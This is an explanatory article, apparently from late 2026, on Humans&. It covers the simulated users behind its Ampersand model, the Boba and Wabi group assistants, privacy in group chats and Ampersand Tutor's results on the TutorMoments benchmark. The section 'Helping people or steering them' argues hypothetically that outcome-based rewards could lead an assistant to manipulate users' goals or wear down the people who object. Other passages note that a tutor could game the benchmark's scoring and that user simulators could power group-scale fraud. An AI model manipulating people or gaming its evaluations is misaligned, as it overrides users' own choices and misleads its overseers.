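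Simulated users also need to vary. A simulator that always played the same believable person could fool a judge who saw one conversation at a time, but it would be a poor population to train on. Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of behaviour. For categories such as feedback, they use the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, where *p_i* is the share of real users' behaviour in category *i* and *q_i* is the simulated share. If real users complain in 20% of their messages and give praise in 5%, while simulated users do the reverse, the distance is 15 percentage points, even if every message is convincing.

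In October 2026, Zelikman was among those debating how to score user models. Much of the disagreement in this field is about what the simulator is for. Liu and colleagues separate two standards: whether a test with simulated users gives chatbots about the same results as a test with real users, and whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones. Humans& has a further requirement, that training on Persimmon should make an assistant better for people. Realism doesn't settle that question, because a simulator that seems slightly fake could still teach the right lessons, while one that looks perfect could be too easily persuaded. The decisive experiment would train two assistants that differ only in their simulated users, then give both to real groups for a few months, but this would bring back the wait that the simulations were meant to avoid.

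### Helping people or steering them

Rewarding a model for changes in people's lives raises a concern that rewarding it for correct sums does not. This concern is an argument about incentives, not a finding about Ampersand.

Suppose a user wants to write a novel. After three months with an honest assistant, she has a tenth of a draft. A different assistant talks her into writing a short story instead, and she finishes it. If assistants are scored on progress towards whatever goal she holds at the end, the second scores much higher because it changed her mind. In a group, the same scoring encourages an assistant to change the mind of whoever is holding things up. Wearing down the one flatmate who objects to a plan may be the quickest way to get it done.

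One fix is to score the assistant against a goal written down for each simulated person at the start, but this would penalize an assistant that helped the novelist see that she preferred short stories. *On joining humans&* argued that people often find out what they want only by working on it. If the goals can change, however, an assistant that pushed her toward short stories would gain points. A measure of outcomes can't distinguish helping her from pushing her because it leaves out how her mind changed.

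A longer horizon helps up to a point. If she regrets the short story in month five, later rewards fall, which penalises the assistant for having pushed her. That requires a Persimmon that can show resentment at having been managed, and researchers keep finding that simulated users lack similar friction. But a longer horizon also gives the assistant a reason to persuade slowly, since a nudge in January can raise its reward in June. Humans& could have simulated people object, leave or look back on how a decision came about, and count all of that in the reward. It could also penalise pressure directly, but would need a definition of pressure precise enough for a program to detect it.

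Unwanted coaching is the kind of mild symptom to expect if this argument is right, but it could also have a more ordinary cause, such as a base model that already gave too much advice.

### Convincing fakes

A good user model has uses beyond training assistants. A fraudster could use one to befriend hundreds of people at once, slowly building trust with each. A model built for groups would be worse, because it could simulate five strangers in a chat who all claim to have made money on the same investment. People are used to doubting one enthusiastic stranger, but less used to doubting a whole group that bickers and makes typing errors.

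Safety filters, which block harmful requests or output, can catch threats or a demand for bank details. They are less suited to this kind of fraud, in which most of the messages are harmless and only the purpose is harmful. Strict filters could also make Ampersand's training too easy again by stopping Persimmon from playing people who lie, lose their temper and manipulate their friends. Ampersand needs practice with such people because real groups contain them. The company could use loose filters in its own training runs and strict ones wherever outsiders can use the model, and limit how many simulated people one customer can run.

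## The first products, October 2026 onwards

Humans& released Boba on 22 October 2026, two days after the first version of Ampersand, the model it runs on. People text Boba directly or add it to a group chat. It sets reminders, sends calendar invitations, handles email, looks things up on the web and helps groups make plans, and it needs the user's approval for some of these actions. Nobody seems to have published an independent review or usage figures by early December, so there is little public evidence of how well Boba works or how many people want it.

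### Planning a family trip

Suppose a mother adds Boba to the chat she shares with her husband, her own mother and a daughter at university, because they want a week by the sea in July. With the functions Boba has, the planning might go like this:

1. The mother explains what they want, and Boba asks everyone for dates and a budget. This is coordination.
2. Three people answer. Boba searches the web and posts four houses with prices, which informs them.
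3. The father still hasn't replied, so Boba reminds him. This is coordination too, but it is also a job the mother would otherwise do.
4. The daughter and the grandmother prefer different houses. Boba lists what each would give up and suggests one of the other two. It is still coordinating, though now with some influence over who gets their way.
5. The grandmother can't manage stairs, so Boba emails the owner to ask about them. Here it acts in somebody's place.
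6. The family chooses, one of the parents books and pays, and Boba sends everyone a calendar invitation. A person acts, and Boba coordinates.

Most of this is the kind of help the company described in January, and it takes over work that nobody in the family gets paid for.

Approval gives the family less control than it seems to. Boba may have gone through 200 houses and shown the family only four before it asks the mother to approve an email. The family had no say over the other 196 and wouldn't know if the search had skipped the town they liked best. Approval by one person also works badly for a group. If the mother approves a message accepting a house, she commits three other people. If all four have to approve it, the father can delay the holiday by not checking his phone.

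### The January promises

The company had promised a good deal more than holiday planning. By early December 2026 its record looked like this:

| Promise | What Humans& had released | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Group chats, reminders, calendar invitations | Delivered, quality unknown |
| Memory | Reminders, which need some stored information | Partial |
| Understanding of users | A model trained on simulated people's goals | Partial |
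| Stronger organisations | No workplace product that anyone has reported | No public evidence |
| People in charge | Approval for some actions | Partial |

Coordination counts as delivered only because the functions for it exist. Ampersand scored lower than Claude Fable on Teamwork, which is a reason to doubt that Boba handles coordination better than a rival would.

Memory and understanding are both partial. Reminding someone about the dentist takes only a stored date, whereas Zelikman wanted a model that learns over months what a person cares about. By early December Boba had been out for about six weeks, too short a time to show whether it could do that. Ampersand's unwanted coaching suggests that it can misread people however much it remembers about them.

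The gap is widest for organisations, because a chat among friends gives little evidence of whether the orchestrator promised in January would work in a company, where people have managers to please and may have good reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

### When Boba knows something the group doesn't

An assistant that talks to people both privately and in groups will learn things from one member that the others don't know. Suppose the daughter has told Boba that she lost her part-time job and can spend £300 at most. Her parents then suggest a house that would cost each of them £600.

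If Boba keeps private and group memory completely separate, it will help them book the house unless she speaks up, which she was hoping to avoid. If it uses what she said without repeating it, the recommendations can still reveal her secret. Suppose the parents think there is a 20% chance that somebody in the family is short of money. When somebody is, Boba always limits its suggestions to cheap houses, and otherwise it does so 10% of the time. After seeing a list of cheap houses, the parents should put the chance at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, even though Boba never told them what she said.

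A better method would be to ask all four privately for their upper limit and plan around the lowest. The others would learn that somebody had a limit of £300 but not who, and nobody could infer anything from being asked. A human organiser could do the same, but the daughter would have to tell the organiser her limit, and in this family the organiser is her mother. The method doesn't work in a chat between two people, because the one with the higher limit would know that the lower one was the other person's.

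Contradictions are harder to handle. The father may tell Boba that the grandmother is fine with stairs while she tells it that she isn't. She should obviously have the last word on that. But if two people disagree about who promised to pay the deposit, neither has a better claim to be believed, and an assistant that stores one version as fact takes a side. It could store both versions with names attached and ask the two people to sort it out, but then the group would need a rule for who can read or delete that record of who said what about whom.

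People can object to any of this only if they know about it. Many group chat users don't notice a bot is present, or they underestimate what it can read. The mother chose to add Boba, but the grandmother may never have seen its terms.

### Wabi and the other group assistants

Another group assistant came out earlier in the same week as Boba. On 19 October, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, opened Wabi 2.0 to the public. People start a shared thread for an activity and invite others to it. The assistant can help plan a trip and build a calendar or tracker inside the chat, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. Wabi is free and has no settled business model, which will make it harder for others to charge for the same thing.

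Wabi may send users' requests, and data from the accounts they link, to AI providers including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It says its agreements forbid those providers to train on the data. Wabi shows that a company can offer a group assistant using other companies' general models. Humans& built on GLM-5.3, which has public weights, so it can run the model itself, and fewer companies could then handle a family's messages. But anyone could get the same benefit by running GLM-5.3 without further training, so the benefit is a reason to use open weights and doesn't show that a group assistant needs a specially trained model.

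Larger companies had entered this market earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of ChatGPT group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan that let users add up to 20 people. Texting an assistant wasn't new either. AppleInsider's *First AI agent for Messages business chat approved by Apple* (2026) describes Poke, an assistant that helps with email. Poke launched in March 2026 and became available in Apple's Messages app in June.

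Special training might help an assistant judge when to speak and whose objection to take seriously, but a shared calendar is much the same whichever model builds it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Boba with a copy running on the original GLM-5.3, which would show whether groups notice the difference.

It is also unclear how many people want an assistant in their group chats. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one-on-one. If that was because general models interrupt too much, Humans& has an opportunity. But some people may not want a machine listening while they talk to their friends, however well it is trained.

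### Ampersand Tutor

Better evidence on special training comes from a different product, Ampersand Tutor, which Humans& trained with a simulated learner. The tutor also fits the company's pitch unusually well, because a tutor who does the pupil's work has failed. Humans& tested it on TutorMoments, a benchmark that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced in August 2026.

The benchmark starts from transcripts of real one-to-one mathematics lessons with American pupils in grades 2 to 7, roughly ages 7 to 13. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between scaffolding, which makes a problem easier to get into, and pushing for rigour, which asks the pupil to think harder. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, describe what happens next:

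1. A language model reads the transcript up to the marked moment and takes over as tutor.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the pupil.
3. They continue for five turns, three by the tutor and two by the pupil.
4. An LLM judge classifies what the tutor did, and the scoring compares this with what most of the teachers thought the moment called for.

The test uses 260 moments of each kind. *S* is the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded, and *R* is the share of rigour moments in which it pushed for rigour. In either kind of moment, the tutor gets no credit if it helped more than the pupil needed. The overall score is (*S* + *R*) / 2, according to Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*.

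Each model takes the test under two prompts. The plain one tells it to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The other explains the trade-off between scaffolding and rigour, which is what the test assesses. Under the plain prompt, Ampersand Tutor scored 0.754 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.500. With the trade-off explained, Ampersand Tutor scored 0.919 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 0.926. The older models below come from Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged in the same way:

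| Model | Plain prompt | Trade-off explained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampersand Tutor | 0.754 | 0.919 | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.475 | 0.804 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.412 | 0.845 | 0.433 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.158 | 0.652 | 0.494 |

The plain-prompt result is good evidence that the company's training helped. Ampersand was built from GLM-5.3, so comparing the two mostly removes the head start that complicates Ampersand's other results. Ampersand handled about 130 more of the 520 moments well.

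A few sentences of instruction in the prompt improved Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.433, while training improved on GLM-5.3 by 0.254. General models evidently had much of the ability already and were helping too much by default. This supports the founders' complaint about how companies train assistants, but weakens their claim that fixing the problem takes a new kind of training. With the trade-off explained, Ampersand Tutor and GPT-6 Astra differ by about four moments out of 520, too few to rank them.

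The advantage under the plain prompt still matters to a child who types "can you tutor me?" into a general chatbot, because children don't write instructions about scaffolding. It matters less to a company making a tutoring app, whose developers can write those instructions once for every pupil. Training would be most useful in a situation TutorMoments doesn't test, where nobody has said a lesson is under way, for instance if the daughter asks Boba about her statistics homework halfway through planning the holiday.

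A high score also need not mean that a tutor can tell the two kinds of moment apart. It has three turns, and the scoring doesn't penalise it for both scaffolding and pushing for rigour. A tutor that gave a modest hint and then asked "why?" every time could do very well. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also compare the mix of moves a tutor makes in each kind of moment, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

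D(S‖R) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Here *p_i* is the share of move *i* in scaffolding moments and *q_i* is its share in rigour moments. A tutor that uses the same mix of moves in both has a divergence of zero. When Zhang and colleagues explained the trade-off, Claude Opus 4.8's overall score doubled, but it didn't adapt much more to the pupil (its divergence rose from 0.173 to 0.181). Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence more than doubled. Ampersand Tutor's 0.919 could reflect either pattern.

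On lessons held back for checking, the judge found 90% of the scaffolding that teachers had described but only 55% of the pushes for rigour. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) notes that most models, when the trade-off was explained to them, asked pupils to justify their answers about three to five times as often as human tutors did, while the tutors were much more likely to step back and let the pupil work. A request for an explanation is probably easier to spot in a transcript than a tutor who keeps quiet, so the scoring may favour the models' habits. The human tutors' low average of 0.320 doesn't show that AI teaches better, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have been improved.

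Alexis Ross helped create the TutorMoments benchmark and also contributed to Ampersand Tutor, so a good result on a tutoring test made by other people would be stronger evidence than another one on TutorMoments.

These tests used simulated pupils, so they did not measure whether children learned anything. In pilot runs the simulated pupils succeeded unnaturally often, even though they had access to the original pupil's whole transcript, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as a placeholder for observing the tutor. They also cite a randomised trial in high school mathematics that shows why measuring learning matters. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot improved students' work while they had it but left them doing worse once it was gone, and instructions designed by teachers reduced the harm. A comparable trial of Ampersand Tutor would give some pupils the tutor and others a general model with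 a well-written prompt, then test them all without AI a few weeks later.
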